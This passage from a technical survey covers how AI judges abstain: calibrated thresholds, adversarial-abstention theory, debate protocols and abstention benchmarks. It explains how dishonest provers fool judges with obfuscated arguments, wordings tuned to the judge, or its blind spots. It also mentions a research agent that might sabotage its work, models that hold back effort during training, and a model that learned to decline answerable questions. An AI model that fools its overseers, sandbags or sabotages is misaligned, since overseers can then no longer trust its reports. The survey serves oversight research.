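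All three judges are now several generations old, so these coverage figures probably understate what a current judge could do. A better judge may still abstain on some cases, because people also disagreed on some of the cases the cascade left undecided. In extra human ratings collected for Chatbot Arena, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the cascade had decided, compared with 82% on cases it had left undecided.

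### SCOPE: asking in both orders

Because the order of two answers can change a judge's preference, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, put every comparison to the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and average the two probabilities for the same answer. From the average p they compute an entropy score, which measures uncertainty:

s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The score is 0 when the judge is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. Suppose the judge gives Edirne a probability of 0.95 when that answer comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The average and the score are both 0.65, which is close to the maximum score, so the judge will probably abstain. If it gives 0.95 in both orders, the score is only 0.20. The score rises whenever the average moves closer to 0.5, so the entropy formula changes the scale but not the ranking of cases.

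On MT-Bench, asking a 14-billion-parameter judge to compare the answers in both orders gave an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the probability from a single order and 0.60 for Simulated Annotators. The comparison with Simulated Annotators may be unfair because Badshah and colleagues counted the simulated annotators' votes, whereas the original method averages their probabilities, which keeps more information. Swapping the order also cannot detect an argument that misleads the judge equally well in either position.

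SCOPE sets its threshold with a running total. For each threshold under consideration, the developer goes through the calibration verdicts that pass, subtracting α for a right one and adding 1 − α for a wrong one. The total must be at most −1, and the developer uses the most permissive threshold that meets this condition. For k errors in n verdicts, the condition is

k − αn ≤ −1, which means (k + 1)/n ≤ α.

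The error rate must be within the limit after the developer adds one imaginary error to the count. With three errors in 60 verdicts, the adjusted rate is 4/60, or 6.7%, so the threshold that failed the exact bound at a limit of 10% passes this test.

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks. They used half of the comparisons for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 1,000 times. Judges that ruled on every case were wrong 12% to 27% of the time. With an error limit of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark.

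Coverage varied far more. The smallest judge ruled on 25% of cases from MT-Bench, while a judge with 32 billion parameters ruled on 98% of those from RewardBench, where it was wrong on only 12% even without abstaining. On Chatbot Arena, coverage ranged from 43% to 58%. Strict error limits sharply reduced coverage. With a limit of 5%, the smallest judge ruled on 2% of the MT-Bench cases and the largest on 7%.

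### A guarantee for one calibration set or for the average

A developer usually has one calibration set and wants to know whether the threshold it produced is safe. The exact bound guarantees that the error rate for this threshold is within the limit unless the developer drew an unlucky calibration set, which happens with probability at most δ. Badshah and colleagues claim only that the error rate is within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An average of 9.7% to 9.9% is consistent with many individual splits above 10%, and their results did vary from split to split, most for the smallest judge.

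The difference shows in how many calibration cases each method needs. Take a limit of 10% and suppose the judge makes no errors on the cases that pass. For 95% certainty, the exact bound requires that a judge with a true error rate of 10% would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The chance is 5.2% with 28 cases and 4.7% with 29, so the developer needs 29. SCOPE subtracts 0.1 for each right verdict, so its total reaches −1 after ten right verdicts.

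| Errors in the calibration verdicts that pass | Verdicts needed for the exact bound | Verdicts needed for SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 10 |
| 1 | 46 | 20 |
| 2 | 61 | 30 |
| 5 | 103 | 60 |

The extra cases protect against bad judges that get lucky. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time has an 11% chance of getting ten cases in a row right, but only about a one in 650 chance of getting 29 in a row right.

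With few calibration cases, even the average error rate can exceed the limit. Suppose a judge assigns every case the same score and is wrong half the time, and the developer has ten calibration cases. The judge gets all ten right in one of 1,024 calibration sets. SCOPE then accepts every future verdict, and half of them are wrong. With the other 1,023 sets, the judge never gives a verdict. Half of all its verdicts are therefore wrong, despite the 10% limit. The paper's proof treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases at the chosen threshold, but only the calibration cases were used to choose that threshold. The effect was evidently small in the experiments, which used 1,000 calibration cases. A developer with only a few dozen should use the exact bound.

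### What the guarantees leave out

An error limit applies to the judge's verdicts as a group. Suppose a judge gets 2% of 400 everyday claims wrong and 40% of 100 medical claims wrong. It has made 48 errors in 500 verdicts, or 9.6%, which is within a limit of 10%, but someone who relies on its medical verdicts will be misled 40% of the time. The developer can set a separate threshold for medical claims if there are enough labelled medical claims to pass the test. Dividing the cases into smaller groups still never produces a guarantee for a single verdict.

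Both methods also count a judgment as correct when it agrees with people. If most annotators wrongly believe that Constantinople was the Ottoman capital in 1450, a judge that confidently names Constantinople will count as right in the calibration set. The same happens if a claimant's argument fools both the annotators and the judge. Developers can replace human preferences with a reliable answer key, where one exists, without changing the mathematics, but there may be no such key for the claims that worry safety researchers most.

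The guarantees also depend on exchangeability, the assumption that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration set, so that shuffling the two together would make no difference. Mild departures may do little harm. In one test, Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from some chatbots and tried it on answers from others. It met each target they tried in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the main test.

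However, none of those chatbots was trying to get past the judge. A claimant that wants a false claim accepted can try many wordings and submit the one that makes the judge most confident. If the calibration set contains no cases produced this way, the developer has no measurement of how often the judge is wrong about them. A stricter limit does not solve the problem, because it too comes from the calibration set. A later section works through a numerical example. Using the judge to train a model gradually creates a similar problem, since the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that strategic behaviour by models may weaken their guarantee. Recalibrating on the claimant's latest cases can restore it until the claimant changes tactics, provided someone can still tell which verdicts are wrong.

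### Abstaining when an adversary chooses the cases

Some theorists drop the assumption of exchangeability and study what guarantees are possible when an adversary chooses the cases. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), a learner first fits a classifier to n labelled training cases. An adversary who knows the classifier, the training cases and all the right answers then takes n genuine test cases and replaces as many as it likes with anything it likes. The learner sees the altered batch without the answers and decides where to abstain. The adversary's only limit is that it cannot change the rule that determines the right answers, and the learner knows a class of rules that contains the true one.

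The guarantee depends on how flexible that class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the classifier's errors make up at most a share ε of the altered batch, and it would abstain on at most a share ε of the original honest cases, where

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

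For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 6% with 100,000 each of training and test cases. With 1,000 of each, ε is 47%, which is of little use.

The algorithm behind this starts with a rule that fits all the training cases. It then searches the class for another rule that also fits them but gives different answers on many test cases, and it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such rule produces new disagreements on more than a share ε of the test batch. The classifier then cannot be wrong on more than that share, because the true rule also fits the training cases and the search would have found its disagreements. The algorithm rarely abstains on honest test cases, because they come from the same source as the training cases, on which it never abstains.

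The classifier may abstain on up to ε of the batch plus the share the adversary altered, so coverage can be low if the adversary replaces most of the cases. The guarantee also limits errors as a share of the whole batch, so a low ε does not always mean a low selective risk. If the classifier abstains on 90% of the cases, for example, errors on 6% of the batch would make up 60% of its verdicts.

Protection also takes more data than ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the combined rate of errors and abstentions can fall no faster than √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, whereas the error rate in ordinary learning falls with d/n. Halving the combined rate therefore takes about four times as many cases, instead of twice as many. Noise weakens the guarantee further. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on 2% of cases, no learner can guarantee that its error rate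 and its abstention rate on honest cases will both be below 5%. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) studies a version in which each abstention carries a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule.

The learner needs to see the test cases as a batch because an adversary that finds one mistake can repeat it. Each copy looks normal, and only the number of copies is suspicious. The researchers found handwritten letters that a classifier misread and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each, changing the brightness of one pixel by a barely visible amount. SelectiveNet, a method that decides on each image separately, had an error rate of 77% on these adversarial images, compared with 0.02% on ordinary ones. Its error rate was only 0.8% when the unfamiliar images were capital letters. A basic version of the batch method did well on both tests.

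### Cases that arrive one at a time

A judge often has to rule on a case before it has seen the whole batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives T cases one by one, where an adversary can insert any number of its own. After each case, the learner sees the right answer. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the adversary did not insert the case.

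In their simplest example, the right answer is "no" below an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it. If the learner has seen "no" at 0.4 and "yes" at 0.6, it answers outside that gap and abstains inside it, so it is never wrong. If it had to answer every time, the adversary could force repeated mistakes by choosing cases in the gap, ever closer to the cut-off. The gap shrinks as honest cases accumulate, so they seldom land in it. Over T cases, the expected number of abstentions on honest cases is at most 2 log T, which is about 28 when T is one million.

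With more flexible classes of rules, a learner that abstained at the slightest doubt would abstain far too often. The learner in the paper therefore answers when a mistake would rule out a large share of the remaining possibilities, and abstains when most of them would remain whichever answer is correct. If it knows how honest cases are distributed, its expected mistakes grow no faster than d² log T and its expected abstentions on honest cases no faster than d, however many cases the adversary inserts. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the d² to d. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 cases, its learner on average makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two honest cases.

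Those figures get much worse if the learner doesn't know what honest cases look like. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that mistakes and abstentions on honest cases must then total on the order of √T, even for some classes with d = 1. For a million cases, √T is a thousand. Their adversary divides the cases into about √T equally hard blocks, only one of which is honest. The learner cannot tell which one, so it has to risk mistakes in all of them or abstain in some that may be honest.

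The first method for every class with a finite d came from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), with totals that grow roughly as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off, up to a constant factor, for an adversary that fixes its cases in advance. For any a from 0 up to but not including 1, the learner can achieve

mistakes on the order of Tᵃ, with abstentions on honest cases on the order of d × T¹⁻ᵃ.

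Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore means abstaining on about ten times as many honest cases. Something close to this provably holds for certain classes, including linear classifiers, when the adversary reacts to the learner.

All these results assume that the learner receives correct answers. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) begins to relax this assumption with a learner that tolerates random errors in the answers when the rule is a simple cut-off and the distribution is known.

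### Why the proofs do not cover language-model judges

In these settings, abstaining makes a learner harder to fool, and theorists can calculate how much coverage it loses. But the proofs hold only when the true rule belongs to a known and fairly simple class of rules. Nobody has such a class for judging whether arbitrary claims are true. A language model with billions of parameters can represent so many rules that d would probably be enormous, and ε would stay above 100% unless the developer had more labelled cases than anyone could collect.

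The learners in the sequential setting also depend on correct feedback. Goel and colleagues point out that when the distribution is known, some learners need no feedback after they abstain. They still need to find out when a verdict was wrong, however. An AI judge that supervises a stronger model may never find out, and if a person gives the feedback, the claimant's argument may have fooled that person too.

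Another assumption that may not hold is that abstaining on the adversary's cases does no harm. It fails if the default outcome favours the claimant. It can also fail if undecided cases go to a human reviewer, because the adversary can flood the reviewer with cases that each take time to check.

These learners abstain when other rules that fit all the known answers would give a different verdict, or when they would learn too little from a mistake, not because their confidence is low. A confidence threshold depends only on the judge's own estimate. A panel of different judges is a little closer to the theory, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

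Checking a batch of cases for unusual patterns is easier to apply to an AI judge. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that in some applications it may be enough to train a classifier to tell test cases from training cases, then abstain on the test cases it can easily identify. A developer could similarly compare each day's claims with the calibration set, which might expose a claimant that keeps reusing one successful argument. The check would also hold back honest claims about new subjects. The paper gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which would have no examples of COVID-19. The researchers also warn that such a system may abstain more often for some groups of people than for others, which can itself be harmful.

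## Complexity theory: debates that reject arguments too fragile to check

The learners in the last section could treat a claim only as a whole and had to be told the right answers. Complexity theorists who study debate instead assume a judge that can check only small, simple claims but hears arguments from two models with much more knowledge. One model, the prover, answers a question and argues for its answer, while an opponent tries to show that the argument is wrong. The theorists study which questions the judge can settle, how many small claims it has to check, and how much computing power the honest side needs.

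In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debate is recursive. The prover splits its claim into subclaims that together imply it, the opponent picks one it considers false, and the prover splits that one, until the judge can check what remains. In the Ottoman dispute, a prover arguing for Constantinople might claim that a certain text describes the sultan's court in that city and that the text dates from 1450. The opponent would pick the second subclaim, and the judge would only have to look up a date.

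If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the judge would have very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the prover writes out every step of a computation and the opponent points to one step. The judge reads the number of that step (20 bits if there are about a million steps) and three more bits for its result and two inputs. This only works if the opponent can always find the wrong step.

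### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters cannot always find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from the researcher Beth Barnes. In the example, a number x is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A fast procedure called the Miller–Rabin test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them, and RSA encryption relies on this.

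A dishonest prover nevertheless claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false, but neither debater can tell which. An opponent that picks an interval at random has a 90% chance of picking a true subclaim. The prover then divides the chosen interval into ten again, and so on. The chance that the chosen interval still contains the factor is 1 in 100 after two rounds and 1 in 1,000 after three. The judge therefore almost certainly checks a true statement, and the prover wins.

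In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it in a reasonable time. This tactic emerged in Barnes's experiments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that debates may tend towards it. A confidence threshold does not protect against it, because the judge has good reason to be confident about the one statement it checks.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the prover write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. This loses the main advantage of recursive debate, where the prover only has to spell out the part in dispute.

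### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but no longer require the opponent, now called the estimator, to find the false subclaim. The estimator only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true, and the prover must show where those probabilities are wrong.

The prover begins by answering yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of answers to these subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities produces one set of answers, which a simple rule turns into a verdict on the claim. If such verdicts are "true" more or less often than the estimator's earlier probability implies, its probabilities are inconsistent.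 The prover then gains on average if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses if it named the wrong one. Finally, the prover chooses which subclaim to pursue.

After the last round, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim. The payoff depends on the gap between that ruling and the estimator's probability, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the prover again claims that x is prime, and the judge can check an interval after three rounds of splitting. The estimator assigns x a zero probability of being prime and each of the ten intervals a 10% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. It picks an interval with an estimated 90% chance of containing no factor, and bets that this figure is too low. After the third split, the figure is 99.9%. If the judge finds no factor, the prover gains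 0.001. If the judge finds one, the prover loses 0.999, but that happens in only one of every 1,000 debates. On average, the prover breaks even and gains nothing from the obfuscation.

An honest prover that knows the right answer to every subclaim can do better by pursuing whichever one the estimator got most wrong. An estimator that starts with a false probability must eventually contradict itself or face the judge's ruling. The possible payoff grows by a factor of ρ with each round, so the prover can win back more than it lost in earlier rounds.

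The main theorem has two halves. In both, V is the prover's total payoff, d is the number of rounds of splitting, and ρ limits how fragile an argument can be. Completeness covers an honest prover that has a sufficiently stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims. On all but a small share of questions, and against an estimator of any power, its expected payoff is

E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Soundness covers every prover, honest or not. For each one there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and holds the prover's average payoff to

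E[V] ≤ P(the prover's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator computes more. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, on each question that meets the conditions. One that answers a fifth of the questions wrongly earns at most 0.0031 plus η. Training that rewards these payoffs therefore favours right answers, and developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked.

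The difference between those payoffs is small, so η has to be even smaller. The estimator's computation grows with 1/η² and with 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims per round. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but not how to get one, because its construction corrects the estimator's probabilities using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The estimator also has to suit the particular prover it faces, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

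### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Stability describes how much damage small errors in the subclaims can do to the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(wrong answer) ≤ ε for each subclaim implies P(wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε,

however the errors are linked. Suppose a claim about a drug holds if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For the ten intervals, ρ is 10. If exactly one subclaim is always wrong and each is equally likely to be the one, every subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, yet the conclusion is certain to be.

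The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given information about others), which caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, the paper's last three authors, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim by itself).

Now suppose that x is prime and an honest prover uses the same ten intervals. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before. Its estimate for the current subclaim is off by 0.1 after one split, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. With ρ set at 4, the honest prover receives a reward of 0.001, which is about a quarter of what the theorem guarantees for a stable argument and close to the zero that the dishonest prover received. The two rewards are so close that a protocol that doesn't reward the false argument has to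 reject the true one as well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol is sound without stability and needs it only to be useful. A fragile argument does not help a false claim, but a true claim fails if every argument the prover can find for it is fragile. One stable argument is enough, and training should lead the prover to look for one. For a prime number, it could offer the results of the fast test instead of a list of intervals.

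How much coverage is lost depends on the subject. A prover defending a program can supply enough overlapping tests that the case for the program doesn't rest on any one of them. Mathematical proofs are harder because a single false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and leave debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They hope the two kinds of claim can be separated this cleanly, but it is still unknown how many practical questions have a stable argument.

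### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the opponent can openly object to a fragile argument. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The opponent then works out how easily wrong answers could overturn the claim. If it finds the argument too sensitive to wrong answers, it objects and the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, the prover splits that one, and the judge checks whatever remains after d rounds.

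Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover counts 66 of them in favour. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 were miscounted. The opponent doesn't know which ones, but a paper drawn at random from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of being one of them. Ten independent draws would expose the false claim about 95% of the time.

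If the prover counts only 50 of the 99 papers in favour, a single mistake overturns the claim. Checking one of those 50 at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the mistake. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure, so it objects instead.

Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. The opponent gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

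ρ = minimum of Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of errors that would overturn the claim.

For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and the total is 3.9. For the 50 papers, each weight has to be 1, so the total is 50. The opponent draws subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If the claim is false, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a false subclaim, where ρ is the same number as in the definition of stability.

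| Papers the prover counts in favour, out of 99 | Mistakes that would overturn the claim | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Whoever sets up the debate chooses the highest ρ that an argument may have, and the choice resembles setting a confidence threshold. A limit of 4 admits claims that rest on at least 66 of the papers, and a limit of 10 admits those that rest on 55. The higher limit increases coverage, but it makes lies more expensive to catch. Over d rounds, the chance of following a false claim down to a false statement that the judge can check is at least

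ρ⁻ᵈ,

so catching a lie reliably takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, times a logarithmic factor if the chance of missing it has to be very small. With three rounds and a limit of 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance, and 191 debates are enough for a 95% chance. With a limit of 10, it takes about 3,000. Either is far cheaper than checking everything, since splitting each claim into 99 parts three times produces 970,299 statements.

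No other protocol can do much better, provided the judge is a black box that can only answer questions. Li and colleagues prove this for arguments in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every final question is different. Any procedure that reaches the right conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − e must then put at least

(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

questions to the judge. For e = 5%, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 58 questions. The bound holds even if an honest opponent helps the judge and both can see the entire argument. To get around it, theorists would need some way of using how the judge works inside, which Li and colleagues consider implausible for human judgment. (It may be less far-fetched for an AI judge, since developers have its weights.)

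The new protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. Prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's payoff only on average over many questions, and the estimator's strategy depends on the prover. In the new protocol, the guarantee holds for each question, and the opponent can use the same strategy against every prover. The opponent needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaims are false. However, the prover bears the burden of proof, and an honest prover still has to know whether each of its subclaims is true.

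### A rejected argument can have a true conclusion

When the opponent objects to the list of 50 papers, the prover loses before the judge has looked at any of them. All 50 may support the claim, in which case the claim is true, so rejecting the argument does not justify a verdict of "false". To justify that verdict, a prover would have to argue for the opposite answer in a separate debate and survive. If no argument for either answer survives, the judge should give no answer.

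*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a debate protocol that rejects fragile arguments. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Buhl and colleagues propose training the agent with prover-estimator debate and continuing the training while the company uses it. According to the paper, the protocol returns no answer when a question has no stable argument, which makes it safe for all questions but useful only for those with stable arguments.

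In this plan, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the company uses its final paper only if a checking model finds the paper true in all n debates. If the debates cannot settle whether the paper is true, the company does not use it.

Rejecting true claims during training may also teach a prover to avoid questions for which it can find only fragile arguments, because the debate payoffs give it little reason to attempt them. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a model trained with an overly strict judge learned to decline questions it could have answered, although their judge did not use debate.

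Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument. They have no evidence for stability and leave that box in their diagram blank. They also lack a way to show that the models have explored their best strategies instead of holding some back during training. A prover could also use the same term in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim might then look true to a judge who sees it alone, even though together they do not support the conclusion. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate has neither cross-examination nor counterarguments. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists restoring them as an open problem.

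### Judges with predictable blind spots

In all these proofs, the judge's answers to the final, simple questions count as the truth. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones, such as those caused by human biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to expect systematic mistakes. In its experiment, rhetoric designed to exploit such biases shifted human verdicts towards whichever side used it.

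Suppose the judge believes any statement that has a footnote. A dishonest prover can then split its claim so that every false subclaim ends in a footnoted statement. The judge will accept the false subclaims even if the opponent follows them exactly as the theory prescribes, and stability doesn't help. Voudouris argues more generally in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

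He proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If three jurors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. But on a question that exploits a shared bias, each might be right only 40% of the time. A larger jury then does worse, because a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. AI juries are especially prone to shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that jurors' errors had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in juries built from a single model, and that mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

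Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes instead that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The opponent may mark up to that share of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. To stop the opponent from changing which questions it marks during the debate, Irving suggests saving a copy of it beforehand. The copy decides which questions count as marked, and the organisers test on a sample that it doesn't mark too many. However, the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

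This rule also reduces coverage. A commenter on Irving's post points out that the questions relevant to a narrow topic may all fit within the share ε. In the Ottoman dispute, questions about the sultan's capital in 1450 surely make up far less than 1% of all the questions people ask. If ε is 1%, an opponent that chose its marks after hearing the topic could overwrite every answer that supports Edirne, and the prover would lose even though it is right.

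The 1% error rate also depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could lead almost every debate to the questions it gets wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters reach, but they would still have to assume that the judge is mostly right about them.

It is also unclear how to choose ε when there are no known answers to compare with the judge's. One reply under the post suggests paying for more careful answers, from larger teams of experts with more time, and seeing how often they differ from the judge's. It also mentions raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. That would base the safety margin on how much coverage developers are willing to lose rather than on how often the judge is wrong.

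## Benchmark experiments: sending doubtful cases to search or to a stronger judge

With the thresholds and debate rules described so far, a developer decides in advance when the judge should hold back. Leaving this decision to a capable model would be simpler, but benchmarks suggest that such models often fail to notice when a question has no good answer, and often answer anyway when they do notice.

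### Whether models hold back unprompted

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Abstention rates ranged from almost never, for some models on a set of medical questions, to almost always, for some models on a set of well-known mysteries. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. They often invented the missing details and gave a definite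 answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning.

Most of those models came out in 2024, but newer ones have much the same weakness. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks that require tools, such as booking a flight. Each of the 263 tasks has a version that the model should carry out and a version in which one changed detail means it should refuse or ask a question. A model scores only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 59.5%. On average, the models carried out 81% of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't have carried out.

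Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average score of 28%. In one task, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025, so the model should stop and ask. When the reason for stopping could be found only during the task, the model had retrieved that information in 74% of the failed attempts but carried on anyway.

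More reasoning does not seem to fix this. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports tests of six models that received a photograph and an instruction for a robot. The abstention rate was 41% when the object in the instruction was missing, but under 3% when the instruction could have meant several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones, and higher reasoning effort made them abstain less.

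A model can abstain often without being good at recognising when it should. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models took a multiple-choice test on Arctic science and could decline to choose. With the right answer among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. When the testers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, the rates rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, from 63% to about 74%. Most of its abstentions therefore came from a general reluctance to choose, which reduces coverage and does little to remove errors.

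Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more often with a carefully written prompt, but a developer who needs a particular error rate must also control when the model abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with prompts that state how confident the model must be before answering. Adding a line to the prompt made the models abstain more often, but their abstentions still did not follow the stated threshold. A safer design has the judge report a probability and a program apply the threshold, as in the two main experiments below.

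### Contradictory documents

A judge that can search will eventually find pages that contradict each other. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test in which the documents for each ambiguous question mix misinformation, irrelevant text and several valid answers. If the test included the Ottoman question without a year, a good reply would give both Edirne and Constantinople and reject a page that named Ankara. The paper's method, in which models debate the documents, scored only 34.4 out of 100 on RAMDocs. On FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is correct, it beat a single prompt containing all the documents by 16 to 19 points. A large part of the difficulty of RAMDocs therefore probably comes from having to tell a false answer from a second true one.

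Fact-checking benchmarks can hide this weakness because few of their claims have conflicting evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* uses a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims that keeps the dataset's proportions. Only six are labeled "conflicting evidence", while 66 are labeled "refuted". A judge that always answered "refuted" would be 66% accurate, and one that never reported a conflict would lose at most six percentage points of accuracy.

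Xu avoided this problem by testing judges on 150 claims with the conflicting label. The judges often picked a side, even though the prompt listed the conditions for reporting a conflict, told them not to reduce a conflict to a single direction, and gave three examples. They picked a side about as often on claims labelled "not enough evidence", which suggests a general tendency to pick a side more than a special difficulty with conflict. The exact rates are uncertain because nobody has measured how consistently annotators apply the conflicting label.

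Training can reduce the reluctance, at least on some datasets. *OpenFC* (2026) describes a fact-checking model that learns from rewards for its verdicts and searches. On QuanTemp++, training raised the model's F1 score for conflicting evidence from 33 to 76, a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. The model also improved on all four AVeriTeC verdicts. But it still had trouble recognising conflicts on ClaimPlus, and it became worse at reporting missing evidence on Climate-FEVER. A developer who trains a judge to use these verdicts should therefore test it again on the claims it will receive.

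### From memory to search

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, who also developed SCOPE, gave a judge two chances to rule before it had to abstain. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. It starts from memory, and a program computes its uncertainty U₁ from the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false", using the same entropy formula as SCOPE. If U₁ is too high, the system searches the web, the judge rules again with the results in its prompt, and the program computes a new uncertainty U₂. With thresholds t₁ and t₂, the rule is:

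- if U₁ ≤ t₁, give the verdict from memory;
- if U₁ > t₁ and U₂ ≤ t₂, give the verdict reached after the search;
- otherwise, abstain.

The search uses the original question, so the answer under review doesn't influence what the judge finds. The judge reads the titles and short extracts of the top three results. Reading six or nine results worked no better.

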